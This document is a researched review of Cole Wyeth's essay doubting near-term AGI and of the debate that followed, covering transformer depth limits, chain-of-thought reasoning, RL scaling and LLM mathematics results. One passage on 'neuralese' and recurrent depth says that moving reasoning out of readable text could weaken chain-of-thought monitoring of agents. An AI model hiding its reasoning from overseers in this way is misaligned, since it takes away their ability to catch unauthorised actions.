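# Cole Wyeth's "My model of what is going on with LLMs"

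## What does the post claim, and in what setting was it written?

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, published the short essay *My model of what is going on with LLMs* on 13 February 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the future of AI. Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Wyeth argued that LLMs lack some of the functions that make up intelligence, and that nobody yet knew how to supply them. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, was probably decades away. He no longer endorses the essay.

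### The author and the occasion

Wyeth writes on his forum profile that he is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, supervised by Ming Li and advised by Marcus Hutter. He researches AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. In July 2026 he and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that works on the same theory. One of its job advertisements lists Hutter as research director.

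AIXI combines Solomonoff induction, which it uses to make predictions, with decision theory, which it uses to choose actions (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and favours short ones, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all those programs. It needs no separate learning mechanism, because any program that contradicts a new observation is dropped. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though researchers have built approximations.

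This background shows in Wyeth's suspicion that LLMs do something akin to Solomonoff induction on the text in front of them. In his view, they interpolate and match patterns, and to some extent they discover underlying rules. He rejects the view that they are "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine what they have read. He compares the knowledge in the training text to a net that is dense but covers almost none of the space of possible questions. Nearly every question misses the net but lands close to some strand, and the LLM generalises from the ways of thinking that the strand reflects. On this account, an LLM looks much like the part of AIXI that predicts, without the part that plans.

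Wyeth published the essay on 13 February 2025. OpenAI had released o1 a few months earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had followed with R1. Both are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained further to write out long intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published a plan for the company's next models, which Willison (2025) reproduced the same day. GPT-4.5 would be the last OpenAI model without a chain of thought, and GPT-5 would merge the reasoning models with the older GPT line, with release dates in "weeks / months". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*, reported the plan largely as good news for users tired of choosing between models. Wyeth seems not to have seen it when he wrote. He asks in the essay where the GPT-5 models are, and when a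 commenter brought up the announcement, he remarked on the "crazy timing".

Wyeth was also arguing against a growing confidence that AGI was near. Forecasts had been shrinking from ten years to five to two, and he named *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as one of the better examples. He thought much of this confidence came from talking to a chatbot and feeling that human-level AI must be close.

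Wyeth hedged the essay heavily. "I am a theoretical computer scientist and this is a theory," he wrote at the top. He added that most of his ideas about LLMs had not yet been carefully tested against reality, and he asked engineers to help him test them. He also said that the post was "not about timelines" (estimates of how long it will take to build AGI), though it had obvious implications for them. That disclaimer is hard to take at face value, because his opening argument ends with a guess on the scale of decades and the post belongs to a series titled "I recklessly speculate about timelines". His profile is a better guide to how much weight he put on the essay. He says there that he tries to write academic papers he can stand by in ten years, but writes forum posts to learn, and that the discussion often changes his mind again.

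Seven months after publication, the post had 110 karma (the forum's tally of votes) and 49 comments. Two of the longest critical threads, started by the users hmys and AnthonyC, open with "Great post".

### The argument in steps

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its main training task is to predict the next token from those before it. A program compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. This is supervised learning, because every prediction has a right answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder because the system takes a series of actions, receives a reward for the outcome, and has to work out which actions earned it.

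With those terms in hand, Wyeth's argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of qualitatively distinct functions. It is not one quantity that more data and computing power turn up like a knob.
2. LLMs have some of these functions and lack others. They know more than any human being, yet in Wyeth's judgement they had never done anything important.
3. Supplying the missing functions will probably take new conceptual insights, beyond more of the same training.
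4. In the history of neural networks such insights have arrived over decades, with occasional shocks.
5. AGI is therefore probably decades away, and nobody can say precisely how far.

Wyeth admitted that he did not know exactly which functions LLMs are missing, but he named some likely ones. LLMs do not learn efficiently in context, that is, from the material in the current conversation. They also do not learn continually between interactions. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed afterward, so what a user teaches it is lost between conversations unless an outside tool keeps notes. Wyeth linked both gaps to a deeper inability to restructure knowledge in detail, and he thought a related problem was that LLMs cannot plan coherently over long timescales. He attributed these defects to next-token training, but had to correct that explanation within the thread.

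The conclusion depends heavily on the third and fourth steps. Someone could accept that intelligence has many parts and that LLMs lacked several of them in early 2025, but still expect AGI soon if they thought the missing parts would appear without new ideas or that the new ideas would come quickly.

### Sixty years of neural networks

Wyeth relied on history to judge the pace of new ideas. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a very simple neural network that learns from right and wrong answers, in 1958. It made little progress at first, partly because computers weren't powerful enough and partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons*, published about ten years later, that a network with so few layers could not learn certain simple patterns. Adding layers solves the problem, but first somebody had to invent backpropagation, a way to calculate how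 much each number inside the network contributed to an error.

In 2012, a network named AlexNet did startlingly well at classifying images. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and Wyeth treats it as a more complicated descendant of the perceptron. Later that decade, other systems mastered Go and StarCraft II through RL. Wyeth's impression is that each of these advances took new algorithms and that raw scale was usually not the bottleneck. Researchers then, in his words, "kind of just stumbled on" the transformer, the design behind LLMs, which uses a fixed stack of layers and lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Suddenly a single system could converse, solve mathematics problems and play passable chess.

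Wyeth had written that enthusiasm for neural networks apparently did not return until 2012, and he asked in a footnote for more about the years between. A commenter named p.b. replied that enthusiasm had already revived in the 1980s, after the paper on backpropagation, and had led in the 1990s to mature convolutional networks and to LSTMs, networks with a form of memory for sequences. Wyeth accepted this but kept his conclusion that, since it took decades to get from the perceptron to great image classification, it might take decades more to get from holding "an intelligent-ish conversation" to acting at the level of a human being.

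The correction weakens Wyeth's argument more than he acknowledged. If convolutional networks were mature in the 1990s, and if AlexNet's main novelty was running on graphics processors, as Wyeth believed, then much of the wait from the 1990s to 2012 was for hardware, and those years can't all count as evidence that insights take decades. The later steps on his list, from AlexNet through the game-playing systems to LLMs, are also only a few years apart.

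p.b. had a further objection. The long history is a history of making models more intelligent, in the sense of building more precise models of the world. What researchers had now begun to do with RL was to make models pursue goals, which p.b. regards as a largely separate matter, and the old record cannot tell us whether that will be slow. Wyeth answered that RL has always been difficult. True, p.b. replied, but those systems started from scratch. Shaping a model that already knows how to do each step may be far easier than teaching it the steps as well. Wyeth left that reply unanswered, and it is a good one, because it gives a specific reason why the past difficulty might not carry over.

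### One knob or many functions?

Wyeth's claim that intelligence has distinct parts is about machines with limited computing power, for which planning and learning do not simply follow from one equation. The claim seems at odds with his own field, since AIXI can be written in one line of mathematics. Hutter concluded in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that ideal intelligence may well have a simple description from which most of its traits emerge. Wyeth was aware of this. Where he says that we do not know the component functions for agents that people can actually build inside our universe, a footnote adds "barring AIXI".

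Even such machines may come from a simpler training process. Replying to Wyeth, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that deep learning researchers invent training processes more than they invent AIs. Natural selection, the training process for human minds, has far fewer distinct functions than the minds it produced. Scaling up can likewise let one training process produce models with more functions. This concedes the first step of Wyeth's argument but removes the reason for the third, since no one needs a separate insight for each function if training can find them.

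Nesov attached three conditions. The training process has to keep working at larger scale, which many past processes did not. The model has to be able to represent the necessary computations, and Nesov thought long written reasoning was probably enough for this. New capabilities also have to appear within the range of scaling that anyone can afford. Natural selection shows that a simple process can produce a mind, but not that it can do so at a scale anyone can afford.

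Wyeth agreed with almost all of this. He accepted that a simple training process finds diverse functions, but did not think the current paradigm would find all the ones AGI needs. This is a much weaker position than the essay's claim that "new insights will be necessary", and he gave no argument in the thread for where the paradigm's limits lie.

Nate Showell supported Wyeth with a different argument, that LLMs are "artificial culture" more than artificial intelligence. In Showell's view, they have absorbed far more of humanity's written knowledge than any person could, but cultural knowledge is not intelligence, which is why they struggle with sequential reasoning and planning. This would explain how a system could know so much yet make few discoveries. But it leaves less room for generalisation than Wyeth's own picture of the net, and later tests count against the strict version. *A Neuropsychologically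 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three tests from clinical psychology: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes without needless repeats, and sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. A program generated the text version of the pattern puzzles, so stored culture should help only a little. On text, the best models matched or beat a small group of human participants on all three tests. They did worse with images. In the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the image, although the text held no new information about the state of the game.

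Wyeth's first step would lead one to expect this kind of unevenness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a similar view on philosophical grounds in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals and need not come from a unified capacity. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts this unevenness with human ability, where skill at one kind of task often predicts skill at similar ones.

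Yet there is evidence for something like a general ability. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026) ran the same kind of analysis on LLMs in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64 per cent once reasoning models arrived, which might mean that abilities had become less correlated. But the first of those two figures is based on eight models and the second on four. Larger studies do not settle the number of factors either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one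 analysis of 29 models that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and another in which a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

A strong general factor would not refute Wyeth. As Krakauer notes, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything and most of them learn from overlapping text, and either fact could make scores rise together without a single underlying capacity. Factor analysis also relies on differences between models, so it cannot detect a function that every model lacks.

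Long-term memory may be a case of this. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human cognition into ten domains and scores models on each. GPT-4 reached 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 57 per cent, but the score for storing new long-term memories was still near zero. Developers compensate with very long context windows, which let a model reread a lot of text without learning anything lasting from it. This closely fits Wyeth's suspicion about continual learning. Whether it also supports his third step depends on how hard the gap is to fill or work around. *A Definition of AGI* suggests a module that continually adjusts the model's weights based on experience. Nesov had proposed a cruder substitute in the thread. He suggested that a model that could assemble its own training data and run RL on each new problem might manage without continual learning, at least for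 long enough to help invent it. Wyeth replied that this might happen, but that he saw no strong reason to expect it.

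## Does next-token training stop a model from thinking ahead?

Wyeth blamed the training method for the weaknesses he saw in LLMs. He wrote that training is "myopic" because it rewards only the guess at the next token, and that this makes deliberation across tokens "essentially impossible". He added that a model can use only a fixed amount of computation for each guess. The first claim did not hold up in the comment thread, but a narrower form of the second did, and it explains much of how written reasoning helps an LLM.

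### Looking ahead inside a transformer

The commenter hmys objected that training favours weights that compute, early in a text, information that will help predict much later tokens. At each position, a transformer builds an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and refines it layer by layer until the top layer yields a guess at the next token. In each layer, a position can also use what the layer below computed at earlier positions. When the model guesses the hundredth token badly, training therefore corrects the computation at every position that fed into the guess, including the first. Only the choice of the written token stays short-sighted, hmys argued, because no correction can flow back through a discrete choice of word.

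Another commenter, williawa, gave the example of a text that begins "What is 84x53? Answer with". The next words might be "one word" or "an explanation", and a model can guess either without multiplying. It may still start the multiplication while processing "Answer" and "with", since the product will be useful a few tokens later.

Wyeth conceded to hmys that the point invalidated a "fairly load-bearing" part of his model. He had pictured each position as doing all its work from scratch, with a brief look back at the earlier tokens. He then overcorrected, concluding that an LLM can consider a text in greater and greater depth as the text grows. williawa pointed out that a position in the second layer can read earlier positions only as they stood after the first layer. Information moves up a layer each time it moves between positions, so no chain of dependent steps can be longer than the number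 of layers. Wyeth countered with a published pseudocode algorithm for transformers, and williawa wrote out its main loop for a two-layer model to show that the loop runs a constant number of times, however long the text.

In a model with 80 layers, the longest chain of computation from the prompt to one output token is 80 layer-steps, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. For example, one position might compute 84 × 50 = 4,200 while another computes 84 × 3 = 252, and a higher layer could add them to get 4,452. The model can take more steps in sequence by writing intermediate tokens. Once it has written "4,200", that token goes back in at the bottom layer and passes through all 80 layers, so 1,000 intermediate tokens allow a chain of up to about 80,000 layer-steps.

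Wyeth settled between his two positions, holding that LLMs can remember most of their earlier thinking but get no extra time to build on it beyond the limit set by their layers. He also edited the essay to call the original sentence "wrong/oversimplified", but maintained that the training method does not effectively encourage several steps of deliberation about the user's question. The depth limit does not support that last belief, because it restricts what a model can work out before it writes, not whether training can teach it to write useful steps.

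In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested the effect of extra positions separately from that of a longer chain of sequential steps. Greenblatt gave models 907 mostly easy competition math problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent. Greenblatt then inserted meaningless text before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and the score rose to 51 per cent. This text adds positions without lengthening the chain, because the model does not write it. Dots, dummy Latin and repeating the problem helped about as much. With 12,000 tokens for written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent.

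The six-point gain supports hmys, since the model evidently prepared its later answer at positions where it had nothing to write. The much larger gain from writing is what we would expect from williawa's limit. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, though, and Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helps with anything else. Filler also doesn't help every model. On a separate set of computer-generated sums, it cut the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent, although repeating the problem raised the score to 68.3 per cent.

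Opus 4.5 can solve a surprising range of problems without writing out its reasoning. It immediately gave the correct number of ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). But it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, although there are only eight.

### Short programs and large circuits

The depth limit also complicates Wyeth's view that an LLM generalises from a thin net of knowledge by something akin to Solomonoff induction. The commenter abramdemski thought that description fitted reasoning models better than ordinary ones. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, however long they take to run, and "repeat this step a million times" is a very short program. A network that has to answer in one pass cannot loop, so it needs more circuitry for every repetition, and training will tend to favour rules that take few steps. abramdemski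 called this preference a "circuit prior". For example, the rule for long multiplication fits on a page whatever the size of the numbers, but a circuit that carries it out in one pass has to grow with them.

Reasoning models avoid this because they can write. According to abramdemski, they are in some sense Turing-complete, meaning they could in principle run any program given enough time and space. That makes them much more like Solomonoff induction, though RL does not train them to predict.

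If abramdemski is right, an ordinary LLM should do well when the answer is a few steps from some strand of the net and badly when reaching it takes a long derivation. The amendment also gives Wyeth a reason to take chains of thought more seriously than he did in the essay. He partly saw this when he replied to another commenter, Robert Cousineau, who had listed other ways of extending LLMs. Wyeth said chain of thought seemed the strongest to him, probably because he could see an analogy with the step from Solomonoff induction to AIXI.

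### Would perfect prediction require an agent?

Some people expect next-token prediction itself to produce AGI. They reason that a model that predicted text perfectly would have to solve almost any problem, because the most likely answer to a complicated new question is probably the right one. Wyeth accepts this, but argues that perfect prediction would take deliberation, which in practice takes agency. Nobody knows how to teach an AI system highly general agency, so he thinks nobody should expect prediction to come close to perfection.

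The logic is sound, but it depends entirely on the claim about agency, which is in dispute. If agency can emerge because it improves prediction, nobody needs to know how to teach it. Wyeth himself writes that nobody can prove deep learning will work, "and yet it does work". hmys's correction makes the claim harder to defend, since it shows that next-token training already rewards some preparation for the future.

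Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't establish much. People are the standard for AGI, and they are far from perfect at predicting text, so a limit short of perfect prediction could still be well above human level. Developers also don't have to reach AGI by prediction alone. They can train a model to predict text until it is fairly capable and then train it for something else, as OpenAI did with o1.

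Wyeth's one piece of evidence was that prediction seemed to be stalling. Vladimir_Nesov thought it was far too early to tell. He estimated that by 2028 developers could build training systems with about 2,000 times the raw computing power used for GPT-4, and they had not yet gone even 100 times beyond it. Wyeth acknowledged that he might have overstated the point.

### Reasoning in words

Wyeth had a separate case against chain of thought. Optimists spoke of "unhobbling" LLMs by giving them a scratchpad to make up for their lack of long-term memory. He thought they were repeating the mistake of symbolic AI, the older attempt to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. They were assuming that a thought translates neatly into a symbol that the next step can use "without further context". A Turing machine works that way, so the approach is possible in principle. In practice, he considered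 the translation a hard bottleneck and strongly suspected that the approach could not work.

Each token is a bottleneck, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the representation behind it consists of thousands of numbers. But the words "without further context" do not describe a transformer, for the reason hmys gave. After the model writes a token, later positions can still read the internal representations that led up to it. Only results from the top layers have to pass through a written token before the model can build on them at length. Wyeth had accepted the underlying fact by the end of his exchange with williawa but did not go back and apply it here.

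Wyeth's better reason for doubt was that a model trained only to predict will spend its extra tokens on prediction, and has no particular reason to choose words that help it reason further. RL provides that reason by rewarding chains of thought that end in a right answer. When Nick_Tarleton asked whether Wyeth believed that RL would be hard to extend beyond a narrow class of tasks that excluded "anything important", Wyeth said yes. In a later edit, he specified that the class included becoming a better coding assistant and excluded making discoveries autonomously.

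Others in the thread expected more from RL. p.b. had argued that RL should be easier on a model that already knows the steps, and thought that training on mathematics and coding would lead to other kinds of goal-directed behaviour. Nesov compared ordinary training to strengthening fast, intuitive thought. He suggested that RL might then combine these intuitions into slow, deliberate thinking, which would not have to emerge fully formed. This was an argument about what long reasoning could represent, and he declined to predict that it would happen.

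The evidence on cost favours p.b. The research group Epoch AI found that o1 far outperformed its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, in science and mathematics without using much more computing power for training. The improvement came from RL on its chains of thought. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of R1, according to an estimate that Epoch AI published, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on a model's initial training. R1's RL phase used about a fifth as much computing power as the initial training of the underlying model.

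It was less clear how far reasoning training could be scaled up. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, having used ten times as much compute on its reasoning training. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that such growth would soon make reasoning training as large as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Developers might also run short of suitable problems, and it was highly uncertain how well the training would carry over to fields without clear right answers.

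Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, was more pessimistic. He compared OpenAI's published results and found that giving a model 100 times more compute to answer with improved performance as much as 10,000 times more RL training. A 10,000-fold increase in RL training takes 16 months at the pace from o1 to o3, but more than six years at fourfold a year. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to systematically study how performance grows with RL compute. They fitted S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then flatten towards a ceiling.

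These limits may be real, but they had not stopped progress by September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests logic puzzles and generalisation. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) notes that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI credits advances in initial training as well as RL, so the scores do not show how much RL contributed. Still, a reasoning model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Wyeth's answer to Nick_Tarleton. Wyeth later admitted that he had underrated such models.

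### Reasoning without words

If words are the bottleneck, a developer could let the model reason in internal numbers instead, which researchers call "neuralese". williawa suggested in the thread that RL might work much better on models that could think this way for a long time. In ordinary RL, corrections cannot flow back through the words a model has written, so those words act almost like part of an outside environment. Corrections can flow back through internal numbers, so training could adjust each step more directly, as in supervised learning. Wyeth assumed that the big laboratories already had the idea.

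Noosphere89 linked to an early example, a language model that runs its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. The commenter found it "moderately spooky" that this design worked at all and had no known bound on how far it could scale. Looping raises the depth limit. If 20 of the 80 layers in the earlier example form a block that runs four times, the longest chain of computation behind one token grows from 80 layer-steps to 140.

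In September 2026 the technique appeared in a leading commercial model. OpenAI had used it in part of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), which followed up a report in *The Information*. Looping lets a smaller, cheaper model do more. It also moves some of the reasoning out of the text that people can check, and developers rely on reading chains of thought to catch AI agents that take unauthorised actions. Several safety experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

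OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning and so hardly counts as a neuralese model. The worked example supports his inference, since doubling its 80 layers gives only 160 layer-steps before each token, compared with the 80,000 that a thousand written tokens allow.

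However, depth is an imperfect guide to how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. When Greenblatt made models answer his generated arithmetic problems immediately, GPT-4 got 10.5 per cent right and GPT-5.2 got 25 per cent. More loops may well let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but a larger model without loops would do the same, as Raschka observes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning and examines how big that step is.

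This evidence counts against Wyeth's suspicion that words are a bottleneck. If the bottleneck were as severe as he suspected, developers would have needed neuralese to come close to the results of 2026. According to Pachocki, OpenAI achieved those results with a model that still does most of its long reasoning in text.

### Tools, notes and lasting memory

Cousineau objected that Wyeth had focused on chain of thought and overlooked a much larger range of additions, such as memory systems, tools and groups of models that work together. Wyeth asked whether Cousineau had a particular memory system in mind. He said all of these additions might work, but he saw no strong reason to think they would, let alone that they would be enough.

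Tools have worked well for LLMs, which developers now run inside a "harness", software that lets the model operate other programs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, against 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka had Astra use the mouse to redraw a photograph of him in a browser version of Microsoft Paint. He also cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for RL, which he links to training in computer use. If that link is right, developers now use RL well beyond mathematics and coding.

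Memory has improved mostly through notes. Programmers keep text files of instructions and procedures for a model to read when it starts a task. Raschka finds that these save the model from rediscovering a workflow, but he suggests deleting some of them, because instructions written for an older model can hold back a newer one. The notes change what the model reads but not its weights. That falls far short of the detailed restructuring of knowledge Wyeth described, so notes only work around the lack of long-term memory.

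The corrections by hmys and williawa concern what a model can do within a single text, so they don't address that gap. But Wyeth was probably wrong that next-token training causes it. Reasoning models have the same gap after RL, because developers normally freeze the weights before release, whatever task they trained the model on.

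## Have language models done anything important?

Wyeth based his case on whether LLMs had achieved anything, which can be judged without a theory of transformers. He called this a crux, meaning that he would change his mind on the larger question if he were shown to be wrong about it. He wrote that LLMs "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cares about, and had written nothing that anyone would want to read in ten years, or even in one. In science, he wrote, they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights". By the end of 2026 the claim about theorems was plainly false. People still dispute whether LLMs reached their results through new ideas.

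Wyeth found the lack of achievements telling because LLMs know more than any human. Someone who had read all of chemistry and medicine would probably notice a few connections that specialists had missed. If intelligence were one quantity, a system with so much knowledge should have achieved something important, so he inferred that LLMs lacked some other function. In a footnote he set aside narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. He thought they showed what small teams of very smart people can do with computers, and had little to do with AGI. That is reasonable for AlphaFold, but the same reasoning makes it hard to decide whether a discovery counts when an LLM and some clever people both contributed to it.

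### Who would pass?

AnthonyC objected in the thread that almost all people fail the test too. People differ enormously in whether they make discoveries, although their brains run on much the same hardware and software. Getting from "can't" to "can" might therefore take no new insights, though AnthonyC doubted this.

Wyeth answered that failure is more surprising in a system that knows so much. He also proposed an easier test. He guessed that the top 1 per cent of people make most major discoveries, but many others do useful knowledge work, and he did not see LLMs managing a project that would take "a mediocre mid-level employee a week or month". He had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, for a literature review of his own field. The review had problems serious enough to make it unusable, even though a review requires almost no new knowledge. One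 bad review is weak evidence, and Wyeth said he was less certain of this point than of the main test.

AnthonyC was not persuaded that anyone had given LLMs a fair trial. A talented person receives years of guidance and feedback, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, before doing original work. No one had trained an LLM that way, except perhaps in coding, and a convincing "no" would take hundreds of attempts across different fields.

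AnthonyC also asked what would happen if OpenAI released a new model that summer and by winter it was the lead author, or at least the main contributor, on a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics. Wyeth replied that "this would completely change my mind" if the results were true and at least somewhat novel. This test is much easier than the one in the essay, since journals publish many somewhat novel papers that nobody would call important.

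Robert Cousineau found the crux only mildly compelling, because many people feel that LLMs already help them do important work. He also knew of no project costing $10 million or more in which someone had asked an LLM which fields were ripe for a breakthrough and then had it try to make one. Wyeth doubted that a lack of funding was the only obstacle. So many people were using LLMs, and the first success would bring such acclaim, that he thought the world would surely have heard of one by now. He did not deny that LLMs were useful tools, but his crux was about what they could do without a person supplying the ideas.

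### The first candidates

Abram Demski challenged the word "zero" with a story he had heard second-hand. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no solution online. An LLM explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a modified setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it had come from the internet, but searching again with the details of the solution turned up nothing. Demski rightly drew only a weak conclusion, since a failed search cannot prove that nobody had published the idea.

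Demski and Wyeth then wrote a joint LessWrong post, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*, asking for LLM insights that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and were not available anywhere else. Wyeth predicted that there were none. Demski thought there might be, because an LLM can combine scattered facts into something that no single text contains. In one experiment, researchers trained an LLM further on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then state that the city was Paris. People already knew where Paris was, so the experiment did not show that LLMs can discover something nobody knew.

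In the discussion, Wyeth set the standard as "conceptual knowledge production". Proving any open mathematical conjecture would count, unless someone had constructed it for the purpose. Commenters offered several candidates, and each met an objection.

The candidate in the news was Google's "AI co-scientist", a system built on LLMs. José Penadés, who studies drug-resistant bacteria, gave it a problem that his team had solved but not yet published. The system returned five hypotheses. One matched the team's answer, and another was an idea they had not considered and thought worth investigating. A sceptic pointed out that if you already know the answer, one guess in five is likely to sound like it. Someone else replied that guessing rarely works on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. More damagingly, a commenter found that the team had published a related finding and had given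 it to the system. The choice of problem was also a clue, because the team knew that it had a satisfying solution.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, produced a result that anyone could check. It worked on a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 points. A cap set is a selection of these points with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. FunSearch used an LLM to write millions of programs, kept the better ones and had the LLM vary them, until a few produced a cap set of 512 points. Mathematicians were already interested in the problem, though it was not hugely important. The objection to counting it was that the LLM was specialised, that it was a program-writing component of a larger system, and that DeepMind could not simply keep running the system to get more theorems. Wyeth had set AlphaFold aside on much the same grounds.

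The mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez described in an appendix how LLMs had contributed to their paper. The models suggested an interesting conjecture and, without access to the mathematicians' own proof, produced one that the mathematicians considered clearer and more elegant. The models also produced many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians had to pick out the good one. Critics noted that humans had proved the result first and that it might not have been new. They also suspected that the mathematicians had used LLMs more out of curiosity than to save work.

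One commenter defended the paper with an argument that has held up well. Human mathematicians also think up half-baked ideas, reject most of them and sometimes find a useful trick while pursuing one that fails. If an LLM supplies the ideas and a person filters them, they have produced the insight together. The commenter warned that people who give the person all the credit until the LLM can do the whole job will experience the last step as a sudden jump.

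### Four reasons for doubt

By the autumn of 2025, Wyeth expected every story about an LLM proving an important open conjecture to fall apart. So far, he wrote, he had always been "somewhat vindicated", for one or more of four reasons:

1. The LLM had only written code to go through some cases or improve a bound.
2. An expert had spent so long working with the LLM that it was unclear which of them was driving the proof.
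3. The result was not new, or people immediately improved it or proved it independently, which he found suspicious.
4. Nobody seemed to care about the result.

This checklist is sensible and matches the objections to the candidates of early 2025 quite closely. But it also favours the sceptic, since almost any result will fit at least one of the four items. For example, people improve on good theorems, and human mathematicians build careers on improving bounds.

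### The mathematics of 2026

A paper like the one AnthonyC imagined appeared in August 2026, about half a year later than in the scenario. An unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a particular function, but found something new along the way. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that this function is closely connected to the irregular pattern of the prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, which two of the company's mathematicians did. Claude and another employee also translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the result as significant progress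 on a related problem, but stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. That removes the suspicion that an expert was guiding the agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) gives the details. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. A complete proof in Lean accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.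 At least three of the results were of the kind that might win a human mathematician a Fields Medal.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, not counting the cost of training the model. That is less than the $10 million in Cousineau's remark about unfunded experiments. So Wyeth was probably right that a lack of money was not what held LLMs back in early 2025; they needed to be better at mathematics.

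An invented example shows how misleading the four reasons can be. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the number of steps the standard methods take grows like *n*². The 3SUM hypothesis holds that nobody can lower that exponent, and computer scientists have used it to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve. Suppose an LLM proved that an exponent of 1.999 was enough, and human researchers soon lowered it slightly further.

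On Wyeth's checklist, this would be an improved bound that people immediately improved further. The improvement would also be small. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.999 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, all else equal. But the hypothesis rules out any reduction in the exponent, so even this one would refute it and remove the reason for thinking that the dependent problems must be slow.

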